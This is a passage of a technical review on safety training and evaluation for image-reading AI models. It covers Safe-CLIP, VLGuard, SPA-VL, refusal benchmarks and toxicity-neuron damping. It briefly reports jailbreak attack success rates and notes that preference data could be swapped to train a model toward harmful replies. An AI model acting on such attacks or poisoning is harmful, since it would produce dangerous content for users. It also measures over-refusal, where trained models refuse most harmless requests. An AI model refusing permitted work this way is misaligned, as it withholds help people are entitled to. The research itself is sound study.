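GPT-3.5 rated 79.1% of the resulting captions unsafe, compared with 9.3% of those from Llama 2-Chat without fine-tuning. Twenty people then reviewed 1,000 of the sets and judged that 89.6% of the captions and 73.2% of the images meant to be unsafe were unsafe. More than a quarter of the "unsafe" images may therefore be harmless, and training on those teaches CLIP to confuse one harmless picture with another.

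### Redirection and preservation

Poppi and colleagues fine-tuned both of CLIP's encoders and kept a frozen copy of each for reference. Let $T$ and $V$ be the text and image encoders in training, and $T_0$ and $V_0$ the frozen copies. For each of $N$ sets, $t_i$ and $v_i$ are the safe caption and image, and $t_i^*$ and $v_i^*$ are the unsafe ones. The first kind of loss redirects unsafe inputs:

$$L_{\text{redirect}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\cos\big(T(t_i^*),\,T_0(t_i)\big) + \cos\big(V(v_i^*),\,V_0(v_i)\big)\right]$$

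Training lowers the loss, which means raising the cosine similarities. The text encoder learns to place each unsafe caption where the original CLIP placed the safe one, and the image encoder does the same for images. The second kind of loss keeps safe inputs where they were:

$$L_{\text{preserve}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\cos\big(T(t_i),\,T_0(t_i)\big) + \cos\big(V(v_i),\,V_0(v_i)\big)\right]$$

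In an invented two-dimensional example, the original CLIP places "A cyclist waits beside a car" at (1, 0) and "A cyclist attacks a driver" at (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Redirection might move the unsafe caption to (0.96, 0.28), which raises the similarity to 0.96. An image generator that receives the new vector should draw something close to the waiting cyclist. But the same training might also move the safe caption to (0.8, 0.6), reducing its similarity to its original position to 0.8. The preservation loss pushes it back toward that position because LLaVA and Stable Diffusion were trained to use the original positions, and Poppi and colleagues wanted to swap in the new encoders without retraining either model.

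Each loss also has a contrastive part that links captions with images. For redirection, an unsafe caption has to match its own safe image better than it matches the other safe images in the same training batch:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(T(t_i^*),V_0(v_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(T(t_i^*),V_0(v_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss penalises incorrect matches with high similarity scores. Similar loss terms train the model to match unsafe images with safe captions and to keep safe images matched with their own captions.

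### Results for retrieval, captions and generated images

In the retrieval tests, Poppi and colleagues used unsafe queries to search a collection of safe and unsafe items, and counted how often the first result was unsafe. They also had LLaVA describe real unsafe images and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate images from unsafe prompts. NudeNet's images show nudity, and SMID's show broader harms such as violence and discrimination. I2P is a set of prompts that real users wrote for image generators.

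| Test | Material | Unsafe with CLIP (%) | Unsafe with Safe-CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an image from an unsafe caption | NudeNet | 57.1 | 8.4 |
| Finding an image from an unsafe caption | SMID | 47.8 | 16.7 |
| Finding a caption from an unsafe image | NudeNet | 65.6 | 28.8 |
| Finding a caption from an unsafe image | SMID | 41.4 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA's descriptions | NudeNet | 62.6 | 26.7 |
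| LLaVA's descriptions | SMID | 22.2 | 11.7 |
| Stable Diffusion's images | I2P prompts | 35.7 | 22.2 |
| Stable Diffusion's images | ViSU prompts | 26.2 | 3.6 |

Poppi and colleagues write that unsafe retrieval fell by more than 45 points for images and 30 for text from every source, but their figures for SMID show drops of only 31 and 7 points. The method therefore works better on nudity than on other harms. It also works best on ViSU prompts, which came from the same tuned Llama model as the training captions. With prompts from real users, more than 60% of the unsafe images remained.

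The unsafe examples were essential. When Poppi and colleagues trained CLIP on only the safe half of ViSU, the model ranked an unsafe caption's safe counterpart first 1.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original CLIP and 8.0% for Safe-CLIP. They also tested a CLIP-style model trained on DataComp-1B, whose makers had filtered out unsafe content. On the NudeNet images, this model returned an unsafe picture for 55.6% of unsafe captions, almost as often as CLIP. The two models differ in more than filtering, but filtering clearly hadn't stopped the model from retrieving unsafe images.

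These tests reward a model for misinterpreting its input. If someone searches for an explicit image and the collection contains one, returning that image is the accurate result. In one published example, the original CLIP matched an explicit photograph with an explicit caption, while Safe-CLIP matched it with "Harley Davidson belt inspection". Such a mismatch might suit a public image search, but it would be a serious fault in a tool for content moderators or in an encoder that helps another model decide what to refuse.

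Poppi and colleagues merged their changes into the model's weights, so a user can't switch them off as easily as they could switch off SGM's damping of toxic neurons. But anyone can still download the original CLIP. Poppi and colleagues also advise against removing all unsafe content from pretraining data, because a model has to recognise unsafe material before fine-tuning can redirect it. This is plausible, but they did not test the method on a model that had never seen such material.

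### SafeR-CLIP and the cost to ability

The original study found that fine-tuning moderately reduced performance. With Safe-CLIP's image encoder, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 82.8% on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, and from 54.8% to 50.4% on questions about diagrams. Stable Diffusion's FID on COCO captions worsened slightly, from 14.7 to 15.7.

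*SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger loss when Safe-CLIP is tested beyond its fine-tuning data. Safe-CLIP's zero-shot accuracy averaged 52.2% over 11 image-classification datasets, compared with 74.3% for the original CLIP. Poppi and colleagues had tested retrieval of safe images and captions only on COCO, the source of their training data, where Safe-CLIP did better than CLIP.

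Yousaf and colleagues blame the fixed pairings in ViSU. The tuned Llama model often changed a caption so much that the safe and unsafe versions no longer matched. One pair links a caption about a gun on a table beside a child to one about a cake on a table beside some fruit, although the dataset also contains a caption about a child at a table with food. Another links a caption about a man robbing a cash register to one about a snowboarder. The contrastive loss makes this worse because it treats every other safe item in the batch as a wrong answer, including items that would suit the unsafe input better.

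They made three changes. First, they replaced the contrastive redirection loss with one that has a single wrong answer, the unsafe counterpart. For an unsafe image $v^*$ with unsafe caption $t^*$ and safe caption $\hat{t}$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1+\exp\left[\cos\big(V(v^*),T_0(t^*)\big)-\cos\big(V(v^*),T_0(\hat{t})\big)\right]\right)$$

If the image has a similarity of 0.30 to its unsafe caption and 0.20 to the safe one, the loss is about 0.74. If training reverses those similarities, the loss falls to about 0.64. The caption $\hat{t}$ is the safe caption closest to the unsafe one in the whole dataset. Training began with the most similar pairs and added harder ones later.

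| Model | Average zero-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on safe examples only | 67.3 |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 |
| Safe-CLIP with the new loss | 56.4 |
| With the closest safe captions as well | 58.6 |
| With easier pairs first as well (SafeR-CLIP) | 60.2 |

SafeR-CLIP recovers 8.0 of the 22.1 points that Safe-CLIP lost. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of COCO pictures probably accounts for 7 of the remaining points, since fine-tuning on safe examples alone caused a drop of that size. A more varied source of safe images might reduce this drop. The new loss function helped more than the better pairings did, though each figure comes from a single training run.

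The extra ability did not make the model less safe. Given I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion produced unsafe images 16.0% of the time with SafeR-CLIP and 16.1% with a retrained Safe-CLIP. On ViSU, unsafe captions retrieved their safe counterparts 27.9% of the time, up from 14.5%. The rate rose much more on NSFWCaps, a benchmark that Yousaf and colleagues built, from 35.4% to 79.5%. They had selected its pairs for close similarity, which probably favours a method that redirects inputs to their nearest safe neighbours.

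The method also works on SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP. When Yousaf and colleagues put the tuned encoder into LLaVA-OneVision, an image-reading model with 7 billion parameters, the share of its descriptions of the NudeNet images that were unsafe fell from 19.6% to 9.4%. The model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell from 81.8 to 78.0.

*Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeCLIP, a detector that is separate from the fine-tuned encoder Safe-CLIP. SafeCLIP compares CLIP's existing vector for an image with descriptions of toxic scenes, and needs neither paired training data nor changes to CLIP. Safe-CLIP is the one that lowered unsafe outputs in Friedrich and colleagues' image generators.

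### Removing harmful examples from LLaVA's instruction data

Because an image-reading model can answer in words, developers can train it to recognise the harm in an unsafe image and decline, rather than mistake the image for a safe one. In early 2024, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues began *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* by testing whether removing harmful training data would be enough.

They ran Llama Guard on the instruction data for LLaVA-1.5. It flagged 247 examples, including sexual material, insults to religions and prompts designed to defeat safety training. They retrained LLaVA without these examples and tested it on 200 harmful text-only questions.

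| Model | Harmful questions answered, 7B version (%) | 13B version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model before visual training | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, all instruction data | 26.5 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, flagged examples removed | 22.5 | 6.5 |

Removing the harmful examples undid most of the damage in the larger model but less than a quarter of it in the 7B model. Each improvement amounts to seven or eight questions, so it could be partly chance, and Zong and colleagues had no control model with 247 harmless examples removed. Some of the remaining damage in the 7B model could come from harmful examples that Llama Guard may have missed, or from benign fine-tuning.

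Zong and colleagues then built VLGuard, a dataset of 2,000 images for which GPT-4V wrote about 3,000 questions or instructions and suitable replies. Each of the 1,023 harmless images has one safe and one unsafe instruction. Each of the 977 harmful images has one instruction and a reply that explains why the image is harmful. When they added VLGuard to LLaVA's ordinary training data, the 7B model's compliance with unsafe instructions about harmless images fell from 87.5% to 0.9%. Fine-tuning on a text-only safety dataset lowered it only to 85.1%, so the model needed examples with images.

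VLGuard also showed that this kind of training easily causes over-refusal. After fine-tuning on VLGuard alone, LLaVA answered only 41.6% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, down from 91.2%. Mixing in 5,000 ordinary examples raised the rate to 80.8%.

The "almost no cost" claim in the VLGuard paper's title has not held up on newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21.0% of the harmless requests in the MOSSBench benchmark before VLGuard training and 95.0% after it.

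### Preference pairs in SPA-VL

VLGuard gives the model a good reply to imitate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a worse reply for comparison in *SPA-VL*. They searched LAION-5B for images related to 53 kinds of harm, had Google's Gemini write questions about them, and collected replies from 12 image-reading models. GPT-4V chose the better of two replies to each question, judging harmlessness and helpfulness. The dataset has 100,788 examples.

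Direct preference optimisation on this data cut LLaVA-1.5's average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful questions with images, from 20.5% to 0.6%. About 10,000 examples were enough to bring it down to 2.5%.

The range of replies in the training data strongly affected how well models resisted attack. Zhang and colleagues trained models on roughly 10,000 examples each and attacked them with requests that told the model to begin its answer by agreeing. The attack succeeded 65.4% of the time when the training replies came only from the three safest models, 60.8% when they came only from the five least safe, and 6.5% when they came from all 12. The model evidently learns from the contrast between good and bad replies, which a uniformly safe dataset can't provide. But even the preferred reply in a pair can be unsafe, and a safety classifier rated 11.7% of SPA-VL's preferred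 replies that way.

### Harmful questions about ordinary photographs

A question, like a caption, can be harmless on its own but harmful when paired with an image. For example, a user might share a photograph of a cyclist beside a busy motorway and ask for the quickest way to the other side. Lee, Shu and Xiong call this compositional harm in *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), and they generated training data for it in November 2026.

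They used Qwen3-VL-32B, an image-reading model, as a teacher and gave it 122,218 photographs from COCO. For each one, the teacher could decline or write two questions, one harmful only in combination with the image and one harmless. It also wrote a refusal for the first question and a helpful answer for the second. For the motorway photograph, the harmless question might be what colour the cyclist's jacket is. The same teacher then made three checks:

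1. It read the harmful question without the image, to confirm that the words alone were innocent.
2. It compared its description of the risk with the image, to confirm that the risky element was clearly visible.
3. It considered the image and question together, to confirm that answering would be harmful.

The teacher declined 93.2% of the photographs. It wrote examples for 8,211, of which 710 passed the checks. Lee and colleagues used two examples per photograph, one with each question, and added a safer suggestion to every refusal. Because both examples share a photograph, the model can't learn to refuse by recognising the picture. ShieldVLM's training data lacked this protection because its safe and toxic images came from different sources.

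SIUO is a separate benchmark of compositional harm. Lee and colleagues measured over-refusal on VLGuard's harmless questions.

| Model | Safe replies on SIUO (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 26.3 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before training | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after training | 73.7 | 6.3 |

This is a large effect for about 1,400 examples. Pragma-VL, a much more complex method that uses reinforcement learning, reached 61.1% on the Qwen model with 42.3% over-refusal, although Lee and colleagues reproduced it with less computation than its developers used.

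The safety gain may be overstated. Qwen3-VL-32B both wrote the training data and judged the replies, so its scores may favour the kind of refusal it wrote. The added suggestions also follow the style of the reference answers in SIUO, which has only 167 items. About three quarters of the training photographs involve dangerous behaviour, such as risks from heights or traffic, while only 13 involve hate, which is a significant gap for a developer mainly concerned with toxic content. The comparison includes no model trained on the refusals alone, so it can't show how much the harmless questions limited over-refusal.

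### Refusals that don't carry over to boxes and points

Refusal training can also fail when a request calls for something other than text. In October 2026, Shayegani and colleagues studied visual grounding (unrelated to grounded rewriting), in which a model marks an object in an image with a point or a box. A robot might use the mark to decide what to pick up. They asked five image-reading models the same harmful questions, once to be answered in text and once by marking the image. On questions about direct harm, the models refused an average of 62.9% of the time in text but only 19.4% when marking the image.

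Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with normal answers. They took the normal answers from the model itself, keeping only correct ones, so that training would change its ordinary behaviour as little as possible. They also varied the form of the safety examples.

| Safety examples in training | Refuses to mark (%) | Refuses in text (%) | Over-refusal on MOSSBench (%) |
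|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 78.0 | 15.3 |
| Text form only | 1.8 | 86.5 | 27.3 |
| Marking form only | 94.2 | 95.6 | 55.0 |
| Both | 96.5 | 92.9 | 24.7 |

Training on text examples made the model less likely to refuse marking requests, while training on marking examples improved its responses to both forms of request. Refusals also increased on robot-safety questions, a subject absent from the training data, where the model trained on both forms refused 68.9% of marking requests, up from 4.9%.

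Over-refusal depended heavily on the test. On harmless requests like those in training, it stayed at or below 5.3%, but on MOSSBench it rose by more than nine points. Lee and colleagues' 7.0% might also be higher on harmless questions that look more suspicious. A developer who generates refusals should include every form of output the model can produce and measure over-refusal on requests that don't resemble the training data.

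### Creating and storing unsafe data

Developers who use these methods may have to create and keep the kind of material that others are trying to delete. Poppi and colleagues released only the captions from ViSU, and only to verified researchers who fill out a request form and promise to use them for research. They withheld the tuned Llama model and the unsafe images, which they store where only the project's researchers have access. Yousaf and colleagues likewise decided to release the unsafe captions in NSFWCaps but not the images.

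These restrictions give limited protection. Poppi and colleagues used a public image generator and released the random seeds and instructions so that other researchers could reproduce the dataset. Anyone who obtains the captions can therefore recreate the images. Withholding the Llama model may not achieve much either, since 100 examples were enough to make it.

Generated images can be illegal even though they don't expose real people. One published sample of ViSU's captions mentions paedophiles and a young boy. An image generator without safeguards could turn a caption like that into images that are illegal to possess in many countries. Developers should block such captions before they reach the generator, because checking the finished images would be too late.

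Someone could swap the preferred and rejected replies in preference data and train a model to favour the harmful ones. SPA-VL's images come from LAION-5B, which LAION withdrew, so developers should check them against child-protection organisations' lists of known abuse images before reusing them.

Lee and colleagues' data is much safer to store, because it consists of ordinary photographs, innocent questions, refusals and harmless answers. Because CLIP can't refuse, Safe-CLIP needs unsafe inputs to redirect, but these don't always have to be images. The losses that train its text encoder use unsafe captions, safe captions and safe images, so a developer who only wants a safer text encoder for an image generator could skip the unsafe images.

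## Testing whether the trained model is safer and still capable

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained an image-reading model on rewritten data and compared its harmful outputs with those of the same model trained on the raw data. Researchers have mostly tested rewriting on text-only models. The most careful experiment with cleaned images deleted harmful examples instead of rewriting them, and it tested image generators.

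### The closest experiments on image-reading models

Zong and colleagues came closest to testing a model trained on detoxified synthetic data. They retrained LLaVA-1.5 without 247 harmful examples, but they deleted the examples instead of rewriting them and measured the effect with text-only questions. Kanjula and colleagues cleaned more of LLaVA's data but trained no model on it. Dinh and Jin trained image-reading models on edited images, but they edited the images to remove private details and tested the models for ability, not harm.

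An older study, *ToViLaG* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023), instead added toxic data. It fine-tuned three captioning models on 100,000 image-text pairs, of which between 1% and 10% were toxic. GRIT and CLIP-ViL became noticeably more toxic as the share of toxic pairs rose, while GIT changed less. Pairs in which both the image and the caption were toxic increased toxicity more than pairs with only a toxic caption. The study did not train the captioning models on toxic images with clean captions, which are the pairs that recaptioning produces.

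The same study tested eight existing image-reading models on 21,559 pornographic, violent or bloody images, with ten captions per image. Three models trained mainly on small, curated collections such as COCO produced at least one toxic caption for 0.7% to 3.4% of the images. For models trained on larger and noisier web data, the figure ranged from 11.6% for GIT to 40.4% for one version of BLIP-2.

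Cleaner data could explain that pattern, but so could differences in the models' size, design and pretrained parts. Perspective API, which scored the captions, may also flag words in an accurate description of a pornographic picture.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would train the same image-reading model on raw, filtered and rewritten versions of one dataset. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so the developer would have to replace the deleted pairs with harmless ones to keep the sizes equal. Comparison with the raw version would show how rewriting affects safety and capability, and comparison with the filtered version would show whether rewriting works better than deletion.

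| Missing control | What it would leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| A model trained on the raw data | Whether the treatment made the model any safer |
| A filtered dataset of equal size | Whether rewriting works better than deletion |
| A dataset with harmless examples rewritten instead | Whether the benefit comes from removing toxicity or from the rewriter's mild style |
| Several training runs with different random seeds | Whether the difference is chance |
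| A judge that played no part in the cleaning | Whether the model is safer or has only lost the kinds of toxicity that the cleaning classifier detects |
| The same vision encoder and language model | Whether the difference comes from a part trained on other data |

The control with rewritten harmless examples matters because ordinary generated text alone accounted for about half of Falcon-7B's improvement in the UniDetox experiments.

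Using the same pretrained parts in every model can make the effect of cleaning hard to detect. If a developer cleans only LLaVA's alignment data, only about 1.35% of the pairs change, and the vision encoder and language model keep whatever they learned earlier. If the cleaned and uncleaned models then prove equally harmful, this could mean that cleaning doesn't work or that there was almost nothing to clean. Training another model on data with extra toxic pairs would help distinguish these explanations. If that model were no more harmful than the others, the test would be too insensitive to show much about the effect of cleaning.

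The judge needs testing as well. For SaLAD, a benchmark of everyday dangers, *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) compared four candidate judges with human labels. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 93.9% of the time and the newer GPT-5 only 83.3%, so the latest model isn't necessarily the best judge.

Developers should also test the model without a commercial service's filters. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a text-only benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received perfect safety scores because their providers' moderation systems blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. These scores therefore don't show how training affected the models' safety.

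### What the safety benchmarks measure

MM-SafetyBench, one of the most widely used benchmarks for image-reading models, has 5,040 prompts in 13 categories, including hate speech, fraud and health advice. Each prompt pairs a question with a related image, to test whether the image leads the model to give a harmful answer. Some of the images have text printed on them.

Results depend on what counts as a failure. *VHELM* (2024), a broad evaluation that also covers bias and fairness, measured the fraction of toxic content in models' answers to MM-SafetyBench. Of 22 models, 18 scored zero and the worst scored 0.3%. When Wang and colleagues tested their SGM method on part of the same benchmark, they used GPT-4 and human reviewers to judge whether each answer was harmful. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is not among *VHELM*'s 22 models, gave harmful answers about 45% of the time. An answer can be harmful without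 containing toxic language, as with polite instructions for committing fraud. A developer testing detoxified data should measure both toxic language and harmfulness, but the toxicity scores in *VHELM* are already so close to zero that they leave almost no room for improvement.

ELITE addresses the opposite mistake, counting a harmless answer as harmful. Kanjula and colleagues explain that image-reading models often answer a harmful prompt with a specific, convincing description that does no harm. ELITE's evaluator includes an explicit toxicity score to tell such descriptions from harmful answers. ELITE also uses this evaluator to remove ambiguous and low-quality pairs from older benchmarks.

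### When the question gives the danger away

Many benchmark questions describe the danger in the image, so a model can refuse without looking at the picture. One example shows firearms and asks which would be best for an undetected killing. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this visual safety information leakage. They ran a safety classifier on four benchmarks, once with the images and once with only the questions. In each benchmark, the classifier flagged fewer than 1% of the examples as harmful with the image but not without it.

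They then built VLSBench, which has 2,241 image-question pairs without this leakage. GPT-4o reworded each harmful question until it no longer revealed the danger. In one pair, the image shows drugs and syringes, and the question asks how much to use for fast results with "this equipment". The table below shows the share of safe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B after different kinds of safety training. SafeBench is one of the four leaky benchmarks.

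| Safety training | SafeBench (%) | VLSBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 6.6 |
| Text-only examples | 96.4 | 14.0 |
| Images with safe replies (VLGuard) | 99.2 | 21.3 |
| Images with preferred and rejected replies (SPA-VL) | 96.6 | 27.0 |

Text-only training looks as good as training with images on SafeBench, but it helps much less on VLSBench, where no method in the table does well. A developer who cleaned only the text in a multimodal dataset could get an excellent result on a benchmark whose text prompts reveal what is dangerous in the images, even if the model had learned nothing about dangerous images.

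GPT-4o helped build VLSBench and also judged the answers, so its own score of 21.4% should be read with some caution. This is less of a concern for the gap between text-only and image-based training, because GPT-4o judged both.

### Benchmarks and scores in 2026

MM-SafetyBench is still in use. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compared five image-reading models on it, along with SIUO and MemeSafetyBench. SIUO tests harm that arises only from the image and question together, and MemeSafetyBench uses internet memes. The scores are percentages of safe answers.

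| Model | MM-SafetyBench | SIUO | MemeSafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 97.0 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4 | 95.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 89.9 | 98.2 | 80.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 85.3 | 87.4 | 55.4 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 78.8 | 94.6 | 60.5 |

These models are no longer the newest, but their scores show which tests still have room to detect an improvement. The models' scores differ most on memes, which are the closest of the three to the hateful material in web data. The SIUO scores look too high, possibly because the judge, Qwen3Guard, is a text classifier. It can't see the image, so it may rate an answer as safe when the answer is dangerous only because of what the image shows.

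In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found many weak examples in two of these benchmarks. They kept only 430 pairs from MM-SafetyBench and 129 from SIUO, rejecting others because the image and text didn't convey the intended danger or the supposed harm was far-fetched. They then expanded the set to 3,801 pairs in which the image and the text each hide the harmful intent to a low, medium or high degree.

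On this benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers 34.4% of the time, although its unsafe rates in the January comparison were below 10% on both MM-SafetyBench and SIUO. The judges and many of the prompts differ, so a developer can't compare a raw-data baseline from one paper with a cleaned-data model tested in another.

*SafeRI* (September 2026) used the test portion of SPA-VL, the HADES attack benchmark, and MSSBench. MSSBench has 1,960 pairs, half with a safe visual context and half with an unsafe one, so a model that refuses everything scores badly. ELITE and *VHELM* seem less common in recent evaluations.

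### How many prompts and training runs

Suppose a model trained on raw data gives harmful answers to 10% of 500 prompts, and a model trained on rewritten data gives harmful answers to 7% of another 500. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{500} + \frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{500}} \approx 0.0176$$

The difference of 0.03 is about 1.7 standard errors, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. Two equally safe models would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. A developer would need about 1,350 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With SIUO's 167 items, the same gap would be about one standard error.

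Giving both models the same prompts usually helps, because the developer can count the prompts on which only one model gives a harmful answer. If there were 30 such prompts for the raw-data model and 15 for the detoxified-data model, the difference would still be 15 prompts, or 3%, but it would now be $15/\sqrt{45}$, or about 2.2, standard errors.

Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. In the image-generator experiment, five copies trained on the same cleaned data had unsafe rates between 14.5% and 19.3%. If the standard deviation between runs is two percentage points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points from this variation alone. Five runs of each model would reduce it to about 1.3 points. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from training several smaller models than from training a single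 large one.

### Whether the model can still do its job

A model can score well on safety because it has become less capable. One method that Hu and colleagues tested makes a model unlearn harmful text. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's safety on SafeBench to 99.8%, but the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about images, fell from 29.8 to zero because the model kept repeating itself. Several checks are necessary because each can reveal a different failure.

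| Check | Possible test | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| General image understanding | MMBench, MM-Vet | The model gives fewer harmful answers because it gives fewer good answers of any kind |
| Reading text in images | TextVQA | New captions left out signs and labels |
| Factual recall | TriviaQA, questions about named places | Rewriting removed names, dates or other facts |
| Variety of output | Distinct word pairs, length of replies | The model avoids insults by being brief or repetitive |
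| Recognising toxic content | Images and text with human safety labels | The model can no longer help moderators |
| Over-refusal | MOSSBench, the safe half of MSSBench | The model refuses harmless requests |
| Retest after benign fine-tuning | The same safety tests after harmless further training | The safety gain disappears when somebody adapts the model |

Safety tests should also record whether an answer makes sense, which Shi and colleagues measure as a relevance rate. For innocently worded questions, this rate fell from 93% to 50.8% as the danger in the image became harder to see. An irrelevant answer may be harmless, but it doesn't show that the model understood the risk. Similarly, Shayegani and colleagues count a failure to mark any object as a refusal, so they separately report how well each model can locate objects.

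Another solution is to count only answers that are both safe and useful. *Safe Semantics, Unsafe Interpretations* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this for images and questions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Of GPT-4o's answers, 58.9% were safe, 92.1% were useful, and 55.0% were both.

Testing for over-refusal and recognition requires examples that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 image-text pairs and had people label each one safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline pairs deal with a harmful subject without harmful intent, such as a history question about a violent photograph, and deserve a helpful answer. When the researchers changed Gemini 1.5's instructions to make it more helpful, its refusal rate fell from 62.4% to 10.4% on borderline requests, but also from 90.8% to 53.9% on unsafe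 ones. A study that reported only one of these rates could make the change look entirely good or entirely bad.

Their classification results also show why a recognition test needs harmless examples. GLM-4.1V, an image-reading model with 9 billion parameters, correctly labelled 95.7% of MM-SafetyBench but only 40.8% of *VLSU*, the lowest score of any model on that set, apparently because it called too many examples unsafe.

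For models trained on cleaned data, recognition is perhaps the most important ability to check, because critics of filtering expect it to suffer. *ToViLaG* found signs of such a loss with a different method, which adds a small layer to captioning models to remove toxic information. With this layer, BLIP wrote toxic captions for 5.2% of toxic images, down from 34.6%, but the match between its captions and the images, measured with CLIP, fell from 28.2 to 17.5. Human reviewers rated the quality of 50 captions about the same as before. Yet in one published example, GIT's caption changed from "Dead girl with a dirty face" to "A girl sitting on a bed", which would cause a moderator relying on it to miss the problem.

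Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety in both text-only models and image generators, so a developer should repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. Every model in the comparison should get the same fine-tuning data, because a large difference in safety after pretraining may be small by the time anyone uses the models.

### How SGM compares

Training several models from scratch is expensive. SGM, which damps toxicity-related neurons in a finished model, is a much cheaper alternative. Wang and colleagues built it in three steps:

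1. They collected 2,163 pairs of toxic and non-toxic examples, each with an image and text, and ran them through the model. For every neuron in selected layers where image and text information mix, they recorded its highest activation on each example.
2. They calculated how well each neuron separates toxic from non-toxic examples. The score $a$ is the probability that a random toxic example activates the neuron more strongly than a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is chance.
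3. While the model answers a request, they multiply the activation of each neuron that scores above 0.5 by $\lambda = 2(1-a)$.

A neuron with a score of 0.8 keeps 40% of its activation, and one with a score of 0.55 keeps 90%. Because the cut-off is at chance level, SGM also slightly alters many neurons that have little to do with toxicity.

The headline drop from 45.0% to 4.5% is the average for one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on two versions of the MM-SafetyBench images. The comparison method, ECSO, has the model check its own answer and, if it is unsafe, answer again using a written description instead of the image.

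| Method | Harmful answers, generated images (%) | Harmful answers, images with added text (%) | Refusals (%) | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 44 | 0.6 | 25.1 |
| ECSO | 12 | 15 | 40.7 | 24.4 |
| SGM | 3 | 6 | 0.2 | 23.4 |
| SGM and ECSO together | 4 | 4 | – | – |

The test used 313 examples, enough to establish a drop of 40 points but not to distinguish 3% from 4%. SGM also reduced harm in three other image-reading models, whose MM-Vet scores changed by between -1.9 and +0.2 points. In three of the four models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score for reading text in images fell by 2.9 to 4.3 points, more than the overall score did.

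Calibrating SGM on images as well as text preserved much more of the model's ability than calibrating it on text alone. Both versions cut harmful answers to 6%, so measuring harm alone would not have shown this difference. Of the text-only version's 313 answers, 161 were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 for SGM. The text-only version kept 78.7% of the original MM-Vet score, while SGM kept 92.9%.

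SGM's refusal rate of 0.2% means the model answered nearly every harmful request with something the judges considered harmless. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of those answers were relevant, and they acknowledge that a low refusal rate doesn't show how the model handles harmless discussion of sensitive subjects. Some calibration images also came from MM-SafetyBench. The test examples were different, but a benchmark from another source, such as VLSBench, would be harder.

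These results can't show whether cleaner data would have made SGM unnecessary, because every model in the study had already been trained on its usual data. A developer could test this by applying SGM to both the raw-data and the rewritten-data models in a fair comparison. If SGM made little difference to the rewritten-data model, rewriting may already have achieved most of the same reduction in toxicity. But SGM might also have fewer distinct toxic neurons to find in that model, since Li and colleagues found that text-only models represent toxicity more clearly when trained on more toxic data.
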